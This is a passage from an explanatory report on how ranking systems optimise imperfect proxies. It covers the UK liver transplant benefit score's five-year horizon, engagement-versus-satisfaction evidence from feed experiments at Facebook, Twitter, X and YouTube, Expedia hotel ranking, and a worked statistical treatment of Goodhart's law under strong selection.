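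An operator can ask whether its own users would be worse off than today if everything the formula ignores fell to its minimum. They may well be if the formula replaces a chronological feed full of friends' posts. But even a fairly crude formula could improve a queue that staff had been sorting at random.

### When omission does little harm

The harm arises only if x₁ and x₂ compete for a shared budget. If each had its own budget of ten, raising x₁ to its limit would leave x₂ unchanged. The operator would miss the chance to improve x₂ but would lose nothing it already had.

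Items in a ranking compete for position, but that doesn't mean their attributes compete for resources. In the earlier example of three posts, ranking by clicks put post A first, although it was the post the user was least likely to call worth their time. If the most clickable post had also been the most worthwhile, leaving out the survey answer would have done no harm. The harm from an omission therefore depends partly on which items are available, and that can change even if nobody changes the formula.

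Goods that the specification omits may also increase along with the ones it measures. A support desk that counts only solved tickets will probably make its customers happier, as long as staff have to solve customers' problems to raise the count. Neth warns that optimisation can easily break such correlations, which is also the concern behind Goodhart's law. Once closing tickets early also raises the count, staff can improve the measure at the customers' expense.

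Sometimes the proxy already contains what matters most. Neth gives a case where utility is x + 2y, the two attributes share a budget of 5, and the proxy counts only y. A unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x, so the operator should want the whole budget to go into y. Optimising the proxy produces this same allocation, with x at zero, so leaving x out does no harm.

Weak search also limits the damage. In the square-root example, a system that stops anywhere between 1 and 9 does no worse than its starting point, and one that stops at 5 gets the best possible result from a proxy that ignores half of what matters. The theorems describe where the process ends up, not how quickly it gets there. An operator that only reorders a short list of ordinary posts may never get close to that endpoint.

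These exceptions cover a lot of everyday ranking and help explain why incomplete formulas so often work reasonably well. But an operator can't tell from the proxy score whether one of them applies.

### Nearly right proxies

When operators leave out a consideration, they usually test the result by comparing scores with reviewers' judgements or survey answers. They might expect a formula to be safe if it passes a strict enough test. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether passing such a test can be enough.

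Their paper, published in August 2026, treats a proxy as any value function that passes a test of closeness to the true one. It calls a proxy catastrophic if pursuing it with ever greater power drives true value to its lowest possible level, whatever search method the system uses. They illustrate this with a railway junction where an automated system sets two switches. People value both trains going straight on at 0.9. If one train turns, the value is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is, and if both turn, they crash, with a value of 0. A system could match these values for three of the four outcomes but value the crash at 1.0, and it would then choose the crash.

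The paper's most general theorem covers worlds that vary continuously. The test requires that the proxy rarely differ from true value by more than a small tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the permitted disagreements, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. To construct one, Cross and colleagues start with the true value function, find the worst possible state, and add a narrow spike there that reaches the maximum score. A random check is very unlikely to land on the spike, but a powerful enough search for high scores will find it.

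Sorting selects for high scores, so a ranking can have the same weakness. If one of a million posts has a badly inflated score, reviewers who check a random thousand have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but the system puts it at the top.

The result is less bleak in finite worlds where people consider some states perfect. For example, if 9 out of 100 states are perfect and the rest vary in value, a proxy can be catastrophic only if its valuation differs from people's on at least 10 states, whereas a difference on one state can be enough if none are perfect.

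Cross and colleagues' theorem establishes that a catastrophic proxy exists, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce it. They describe the proxy in their proof as "not particularly natural", and they expect that most natural proxies passing a strict test would be well aligned with people's values. Estimating the probability of disaster would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce, and they leave that for later work.

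The caveat matters a lot for ordinary ranking systems because a feed chooses only among posts that already exist, which is much weaker than the unlimited search in the theorem. The theorem is a good reason not to treat agreement on a random sample as proof of safety, but it is a poor basis for predicting that any particular feed will fail.

### When everything is included but the weights are wrong

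Another of the paper's results is closer to daily practice because it concerns a proxy that leaves nothing out. Cross and colleagues give the example of an automated restaurant manager whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. If the objective gives the two the wrong relative weights, the system may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate the food.

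The theorem limits how bad this can get. The system always ends up in a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, so it at least does not waste resources. But if people would value one of these states very little, some proxy that includes every attribute will lead there.

The effect of a wrong weight depends sharply on the shape of the frontier, as the square-root example shows. Suppose the operator adds x₂ to the proxy but weights it slightly too low, so the proxy is x₁ + 0.9x₂. With a fixed total of 10, every unit moved from x₂ to x₁ raises the score by 0.1, so the system moves all the way to (10, 0). True utility is then 3.16, the same as if the operator had left x₂ out.

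If the constraint is instead x₁² + x₂² ≤ 100, each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the other. The same proxy then leads to about (7.4, 6.7), with a true utility of 5.31 out of a possible 5.32. The error in the weights that ruined the first case has little effect here. An operator that discovers a missing consideration therefore can't assume that adding a term for it will fix the ranking.

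### Livers and the years after the fifth

The UK's scheme for allocating donated livers makes an omission easy to see, because its score is a prediction over a stated period. Before March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre offered them to patients according to estimated need. The scheme could instead favour the patients who would live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain most from one.

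In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, set up a group to compare the options. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the rule with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended ranking by benefit. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the scheme's developers used national records to build one model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated each rule on patients whose records they hadn't used to build the models. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and gave the population the most years of life.

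For each donated liver, the Transplant Benefit Score of a patient is

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the list

The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The scheme then offers the liver to compatible patients in order of score, highest first.

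The score determines who receives a liver in only some transplants. The most urgent patients come first, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to local centres, which choose the recipients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, a little over a third, came through the benefit ranking.

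The five-year limit means the score omits any life a patient gains after the fifth year. Two hypothetical patients show the effect, assuming for simplicity that their lifespans are known exactly.

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with this liver | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 years | 35 years | 32 years | 2 years |
| Aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

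The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years, but the score puts the older patient first. Both would live more than five years with the liver, so the first half of the formula counts five years for each. Their order depends only on the second half, which ranks whoever would die sooner without a transplant higher. Among patients who are likely to do well after surgery, a score designed to measure benefit therefore works much like a measure of need. With these figures, the younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 14 years.

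A younger patient ranks lower when the model predicts they would survive longer without a transplant, because the cut-off excludes the later decades that might have made up the difference. The cut-off alone doesn't lower their rank. If both patients had three years left without a transplant, they would tie.

Events after 2018 broadly fit this account. In the modelling study *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) write that the new score redirected livers from younger patients to older ones, evened out mortality across age groups and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list.

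The five-year limit may not be the only cause of the redirection. The score also uses age to predict survival, and the weight it gives to age could favour older patients even with a much longer horizon. The score itself may not be the only reason for the change in who gets livers. In the ninety-month review, the age mix of recipients also changed significantly for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which the score doesn't allocate. Centres may have been giving those livers to patients whose scores were too low to get other livers, or something else may have been changing too.

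### The case for the scheme

The scheme's defenders can point out that it did what its designers asked. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* promised more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the list. In the first two years, deaths on the list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining it, and survival after a transplant was no worse. In the table above, the older patient has a year to live and the younger one has three. Many people would give the liver to the older patient for that reason alone, and the younger one might receive another in time.

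There is also a practical argument for a short horizon. Statisticians can check a five-year prediction after five years, but a thirty-year prediction would rely on data from patients who had transplants decades ago, when treatment was different.

Later results are less clear-cut. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The ninety-month review reports 6% to 12% in the years since, so at least one year was worse than before. Those years include the pandemic, when the scheme stopped offering livers to named patients for more than three months. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

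These figures are not enough to judge whether the complaint about younger patients is justified. Deaths on the list and survival after one year both fall inside the five-year window, so a scheme could do well on both while losing years of life beyond it. To measure the effect of the omission, researchers would have to compare recipients' whole expected lifespans under different rules.

### What has changed in the liver scheme

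NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the score twice, but neither change extended the five-year limit. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the survival predictions. In May 2023, after its advisers had discussed the matter, it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor was statistically significant.

A broader review followed, and in March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to help decide whether the scheme should continue in its current form. A month later, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for its details to be shared openly.

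PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. These patients commonly report long waits, which some call "years lost". According to PSC Support, the review linked their disadvantage to the weight the scheme gives to age and recommended that a revised scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended scoring based on need. The charity supports both proposals.

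A purely need-based score would itself omit how long a patient was likely to live after the transplant. It might give even less weight to the decades a young patient could gain. Any advantage for younger patients would have to come from a fairer estimate of need, such as one that included the burden of years spent ill on the list.

The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 changed the rules on splitting livers and on how many a centre can accept at once, but it did not change the score. In a paper from late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant says its statisticians are still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review requires.

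### X and the missing mutual followers

In July 2026, X said that its algorithm had lacked data on mutual followers (people who follow each other) and that replies had come to feel like a "battleground".

The omitted-attribute model suggests how the two could be connected. X's value function gives higher scores to posts that a viewer is likely to reply to. If the system can't tell friends from strangers, it treats a friend's answer and a stranger's insult as equally good replies. Posts compete for places near the top of the feed, so if strangers' provocations draw replies more reliably than friends' news does, they will push the friends' posts down. The feed could become a battleground this way even if nobody at X intended it.

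X's explanation is plausible, but it comes from a company describing its own product, and an impression of how replies feel is weaker evidence than a comparison of feeds with and without the missing data. Angry replies could have become more common for other reasons, such as political tension.

The code that X released in August includes the mutual-follower bonus described earlier, which raises the reply weight for original posts from 5 to 20. Suppose a viewer has an 8% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation and a 5% chance of replying to a friend's post. At a weight of 5 for both, the reply term adds 0.40 to the score of the stranger's post and 0.25 to the friend's. With the bonus, it adds 1.00 to the friend's. The viewer would then have to be four times as likely to reply to a stranger's post as to a friend's for the two to score equally on that term.

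Facebook's experience suggests that X's bonus for replies between mutual followers may only partly solve the problem. Facebook's scale also favoured friends over strangers, yet a stranger's long insult still scored higher than a like. Mutual followers can also quarrel, and X's bonus would apply equally to those replies.

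## Does ranking by engagement serve the users and the product?

Most companies that run feeds rank content mainly by predicted replies, likes and viewing time, even though they know a reply can be an insult. They have good reasons for this, and some concern users' interests as well as their own.

### The case for engagement

Economists have usually trusted revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, more than stated preferences, which people report themselves. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, survey answers may not predict what people do, and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. If someone watches cooking videos to the end every evening, an operator that infers an interest in cooking will usually be right.

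Records of behaviour are also far more plentiful than survey answers. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add that behavioural signals avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, on which one person's four stars may be another's three. Even someone with no commercial interest would have to rely on behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for the user's own benefit but, without further information, would still have to favour whatever the user engages with.

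The best evidence for engagement ranking is that people use the product more. Operators test this by giving some users a roughly chronological feed instead. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results.

| Experiment | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, in a 2018 internal document | Time spent fell 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent fell 20% on average over three months |
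| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent fell 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, a group without the ranked feed since 2016 | Users saw about 38% fewer posts a day |

The 2020 results come from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study of consenting users during the US election. Nearly 7,200 adults on Facebook and 8,800 on Instagram got the chronological feed, according to Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*.

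More time on a product could mean that people find it harder to stop using, so return visits are better evidence that they value it. Several companies at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years. The companies reported that these users spent less time on the product and had substantially lower retention, but did not publish the retention figures. Platformer describes an earlier Facebook test in which people came back less often the longer their feed stayed chronological.

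### What the experiments compared

Cunningham and colleagues note that the ordinary feeds in these experiments ranked by engagement and many other factors, including quality measures, and that the chronological feeds typically kept some quality filters and rules for variety. The experiments therefore compared a company's whole ranking system with a much simpler one, so they can't show how much of the extra use came from predicting engagement.

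In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the increase to the loss of a separate part of Meta's ranking, which demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. If so, the increase is not evidence in favour of ranking by engagement. The chronological feed also cut hateful and intolerant content almost in half, so the ordinary ranking was not better for users on both measures.

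Chronological order is also a weak baseline. A person who follows 500 accounts sees the newest posts first, including those from an account that posts forty times a day. An operator whose ranking beats it has shown that some ranking is useful, but not that engagement is the best thing to rank by.

The experiments also don't measure how ranking affects what people post. They changed the feeds of a few thousand readers while everyone else kept posting for an audience with ranked feeds. If a company changed everyone's feed, people might write different posts, and no experiment of this design would detect that.

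### When people use more than they want

Cunningham and colleagues quote one of the clearest statements of the case against ranking by engagement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer those posts come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

Kleinberg and colleagues explain how ranking by engagement can fail users even when the operator isn't greedy. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will move it. A host who judges only by how much the guest ate will refill it either way.

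In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's benefit counts. The user sees one item after another, each worth v on average while the user still has a reason to be there. W is the value of spending the time on something else. After each item, the user still has a reason to stay with probability q. The item also tempts the user straight on to the next one with probability p, whether or not the reflective side wants to continue. They call p the content's "moreishness".

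A session then has two parts. The user first views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but may be drawn through a further p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no benefit and use up time worth W each. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective side decides not to open the app at all.

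Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. The operator starts with a feed that never tempts anyone to stay too long, then tries some changes.

| Feed | q | p | Average session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.90 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 items | 20 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 items | 6 |
| More tempting still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 items | 1 |
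| Too tempting | 0.90 | 0.95 | No visits | 0 |

One feed doubles the user's benefit and the other removes nine-tenths of it, but an operator that measures only session length would consider them almost equally good, because one session lasts 19 items and the other 20. As the operator makes the feed more tempting, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.91. Past that point the user quits completely, with no gradual decline to warn the operator.

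Tempting content isn't always bad in the model. If the more tempting posts are also more valuable, benefit can rise with session length for a while before it falls. Sessions can also grow longer without any temptation, as when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because the feed didn't offer a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions isn't the one that benefits the user most, it must either be more tempting than that feed or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

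The model shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. It also assumes that a person's reflective side is right about what is good for them. Someone who opened an app to read the news and instead spent twenty minutes laughing at cat videos might think the time was well spent.

The model makes another assumption that matters for retention: users correctly judge what a visit will be worth on average, so they never return to a feed that leaves them worse off. Return visits would then show that the product does no harm, though its benefit could be close to zero. But real people also open apps out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier, which is hard to explain if every return visit is a sound decision.

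Engagement can be a poor guide to what benefits users even when nobody overindulges. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a service where most users prefer popular content, a minority prefer niche content, and the system doesn't initially know which users prefer which. Ranking by engagement can then leave users with much less benefit than they could have had. The paper proposes showing users a mixture at first, so that the system can learn from what each person picks. If the operator cares enough about the future, this policy gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit and the operator nearly the most engagement. The apparent conflict between user benefit and engagement may therefore come partly from the operator's impatience.

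### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preference differ on a real feed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

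Both sets came from the same moment and went to the same people, so differences between participants can't explain the results. The table gives the differences between the two sets in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers varied.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
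| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Overall, users preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected to the newest posts, but only by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than chronological order. The ones it selected had much angrier authors (+0.75 SD), and readers wanted them less.

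Readers of the ranked tweets felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected the ranking to make them happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for retention and people presumably return to things that make them feel good. In its own experiments, Twitter had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. An operator could therefore have seen good usage figures while choosing political posts that its users said they didn't want.

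The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants also answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, whereas users scroll past most tweets. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' emotions and politics, so those findings don't depend only on readers' impressions.

The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference. For each person, they took the roughly twenty tweets and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The resulting timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

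But Milli and colleagues found that nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed people asked for was more pleasant partly because it showed them fewer people who disagreed with them.

The small pool may partly explain this. Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of the tweets, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to pick. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced attacks on political opponents without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The stated-preference results are exploratory, because the researchers did not preregister that analysis, but they are still a good reason to doubt that survey answers simply correct the errors in click data.

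### Short tests and long tests

Some disagreements over engagement are about how long to wait before measuring it. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking mainly by clicks to combining clicks with watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. A team that judged the change by clicks alone would have cancelled it.

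One account of why YouTube made the change is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas people watch to the end only if a video delivers what it promised. The other is that longer viewing gives YouTube more opportunities to show advertisements. Gamba and colleagues point out that both can be true. They also say it is unresolved whether watch time reflects satisfaction or favours videos that people find gripping but don't value afterwards. Better retention shows only that ranking by watch time kept viewers better than ranking by clicks, so it doesn't settle the question.

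YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, described earlier, likewise reduced watch time only at first. Facebook tested the opposite change by removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important of these had demoted clickbait and pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

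Nobody has established why the result reversed. A plausible explanation is that people click on a misleading headline immediately but take much longer to learn that the feed keeps disappointing them.

The evidence is limited. YouTube's two results come from the company's own accounts. For the two-year result at Facebook, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2023 book and give no figure for the decline. Companies may also be more willing to report cases where prioritising quality worked. But workshop participants from several competing platforms generally believed that many quality measures increase long-term retention, and most platforms give such measures substantial weight even though this reduces engagement in the short run.

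These findings are consistent with the chronological-feed experiments. Twitter's group without ranking was still seeing far fewer posts after several years, so the advantage of ranked feeds over chronological ones lasts. The long tests suggest that adding quality measures to an engagement ranking can work better than ranking by engagement alone.

### Effects on political attitudes

A feed could satisfy its users and bring them back every day while changing their political views. Neither engagement nor retention measures such a change, so researchers have to measure it separately.

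The 2020 studies of Meta's platforms found no such change. Guess and colleagues report that three months of a chronological feed had no significant effect on how polarised people were, how much they knew about politics, or other key attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and detected no effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

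Both experiments took something away from people already using Facebook's ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite change in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could see what happened when some of them were moved to the algorithmic feed.

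Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also shifted users' views on current politics in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions about policy and news. For instance, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on views. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the opposing one.

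The accounts people followed help explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Users who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so those accounts stayed in their chronological feeds. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the Meta studies show that removing the ranking for three months changes little, but they don't show that the ranking never had an effect.

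Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey missed, and may react differently to the same posts. The group that could switch the algorithm on was fairly small, at about 1,200 people, and the effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from ranking by engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, so conservative posts could have risen simply because they were popular. X may equally have made other choices that favoured them. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

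### Hotels, prices and revenue

A travel site that earns a percentage of each booking makes more per sale from expensive hotels, while its customers would like good hotels at low prices. The operator can rank for either objective, and the two seem directly opposed. Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, estimated the size of this conflict from 166,039 Expedia searches in 2012 and 2013. Expedia had ordered the hotels randomly in about 30% of these searches, which let him separate the effect of a hotel's position from that of its appeal.

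Greminger found that cheaper hotels gained more bookings from a higher position than otherwise similar expensive ones. Hotels that customers found more attractive overall also tended to gain more. Suppose that moving a $200 hotel to the top brings 2 extra bookings per thousand searches, and moving a $120 hotel there brings 4. At a 10% commission, the site earns an extra $40 from the expensive hotel and $48 from the cheaper one, so it would make more money by promoting the cheaper one. If the expensive hotel cost $300, the site would earn an extra $60 by promoting it, more than from the cheaper hotel despite the smaller gain in bookings.

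To find out which case was more typical, Greminger modelled how customers scroll, click and book, then simulated one ranking designed for revenue, one for the number of bookings and one for customers' welfare. Each ranking increased revenue, bookings and welfare compared with both random order and Expedia's own ranking. The site had more to gain from helping people find a hotel they would book than from steering them towards expensive ones.

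Other studies of the same data found more conflict between revenue and customers' interests. Greminger reports that Ursu (2018) simulated ranking hotels by customers' preferences in four destinations. Revenue fell substantially in one, fell slightly in two and rose substantially in the fourth. Compiani and colleagues (2024) found a substantial conflict between revenue and welfare. Their models assume that a low position makes a hotel harder to examine, while in Greminger's model customers may never discover it. He argues that his version fits the bookings better, but all of these results come from simulations, and nobody has tested the rankings on live customers. His estimates also leave out sponsored listings, where a site's interests could differ more from its customers'.

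Even so, the Expedia case suggests that behaviour can be a useful proxy for customers' welfare. Greminger concludes that a site wanting to improve that welfare could rank for bookings, which it can count. People are less likely to book a hotel on impulse than to watch another video.

### What engagement is a good proxy for

Engagement is a good proxy for how much people will use a product over the next few days or weeks, and a reasonable guide to which subjects interest them. The chronological-feed experiments suggest that an operator with no better information should rank by engagement, because the ranked feeds that companies have built around it keep users longer than newest-first feeds do, and the advantage lasts for years.

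Engagement is a weaker proxy for whether people are glad to have seen something, and on Twitter, ranking by engagement favoured political tweets that people were less glad to have seen. Kleinberg and colleagues' model helps explain why the effect depends on the subject. They show that maximising engagement gives users close to the greatest possible benefit if nothing in the feed is very tempting and all of it has about the same value. A collection of recipes might nearly meet those conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news with political quarrels probably doesn't.

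Workshop participants thought the better signs of long-term retention were actions that require time, effort or intention, such as saving a post, following its author or registering for an event. Effort alone isn't enough, because people also put effort into arguments, as Facebook's points for long comments showed. Saving a post to read later is less likely to reflect anger than writing a long comment.

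Over longer periods, operators need to measure quality as well as engagement, and to run tests that last long enough to show whether people leave. The known cases don't establish how long that is. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos showed a benefit within three months, while Facebook's result reversed at some point between one month and two years.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for an operator to find out sooner whether its feed is too tempting. It can ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop viewing. The operator can also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with the time they actually spend. In the table above, a user of the "more tempting still" feed wants 10 items and views 19, and the operator can infer from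 the gap of 9 that p is 0.9. The operator shouldn't simply minimise that gap, though, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

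## Why do errors in the objective grow with scale?

A rough measure of urgency does little harm on a support desk with ten open tickets, because the staff will read all ten anyway, but it can do a lot of harm when it orders a hundred thousand. A system can grow in several ways, each of which makes a flawed objective worse for a different reason. The system may choose among more candidates, or its ranking may reach more people. It may run long enough for people to respond to it and for the model to learn from their responses. More of the company may also come to depend on its numbers.

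### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses items whose errors happen to be high | The top-rated product is good, but it was also lucky in its reviewers |
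| Extremal | The measure and the goal are related differently at extreme values | Longer answers are better up to a point, and the top-scoring ones are far past it |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal | A shop pesters every buyer for a review, so the number of reviews no longer shows enthusiasm |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | Customers tick the "urgent" box to get a faster reply |

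Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so they get worse as a system searches harder. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that the regressional variant may not belong in the taxonomy, because Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong and this variant is just the unavoidable error of any imperfect measure. But the size of that error is itself surprising, and it gives a baseline for judging the other variants.

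### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose each post's score is its true value plus an unrelated error. The value and the error each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Posts chosen at random would have an average true value of 0.

The highest of 10 draws from this curve averages 1.54, so an operator that could see true value would get 1.54 on average from ten candidates. A real operator sees only the scores, which vary more than the values because the variances of value and error add up to 2. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √2, and the top score among ten averages √2 × 1.54 ≈ 2.18.

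Only part of that 2.18 is value. When both quantities are normal with an average of 0, the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reduces to

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Here the fraction is a half, so the winner's expected value is 1.09.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best value available | Shortfall |
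|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 more than doubles the value of the winner, so the operator gains from the wider choice. But the operator always gets about 71% of what perfect selection would give, so the expected shortfall also more than doubles. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026), which studies how a platform should pick its top items from noisy ratings, calls this shortfall "decision loss".

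As long as the errors behave like this, the post with the highest score still has the highest expected value, so the operator shouldn't respond by selecting less strictly. Better measurement does help. With 1,000 candidates, halving the standard deviation of the error raises the winner's value from 2.29 to 2.90.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this Goodhart effect as seemingly the easiest to beat, because an operator that knows how large the errors usually are can discount the scores. For example, a shop can lower a five-star average from two reviews more than a 4.8-star average from two thousand.

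### When a few scores are badly wrong

Very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution, but a heavy-tailed one occasionally produces errors that are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of strong selection depends critically on this difference.

Suppose a second scoring system is perfectly accurate for 999 posts in every 1,000, but a glitch adds between ten and a million points to the remaining one. A glitched post will beat almost any accurately scored one. If there are several glitched posts, the size of the glitch determines which one wins, so the winner is on average no more valuable than a random post. In a third system, the glitch affects only bad posts, whose average value is −2. This could happen if the glitch were a misleading headline that raised the model's estimate of quality.

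| Candidates | Winner's value with ordinary errors | With rare, huge errors on random posts | With rare, huge errors on bad posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

With 100 candidates, both glitchy systems do better than the one with ordinary errors. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one glitched post is present. With 10,000, at least one is almost certain to be present, and the operator would do at least as well by picking at random. A reviewer who checked a random sample would find the glitchy scores 99.9% accurate however many candidates there were.

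El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces the change from one to the other through the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring items. As the tail of the errors gets heavier relative to that of the goal, the correlation falls towards zero and then becomes negative. It can become negative even when the errors are unrelated to value, as in the second system. Among the top 20 of its 10,000 posts, about ten glitched posts of average quality rank above accurately scored posts that are excellent.

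These results usually assume that errors are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail. It also gives an example of over-optimisation with heavy-tailed error.

Scores in real ranking systems can be very uneven. Facebook's were when they had no upper limit, but nobody has said how many of its extreme scores were mistakes.

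### Over-optimising a reward model

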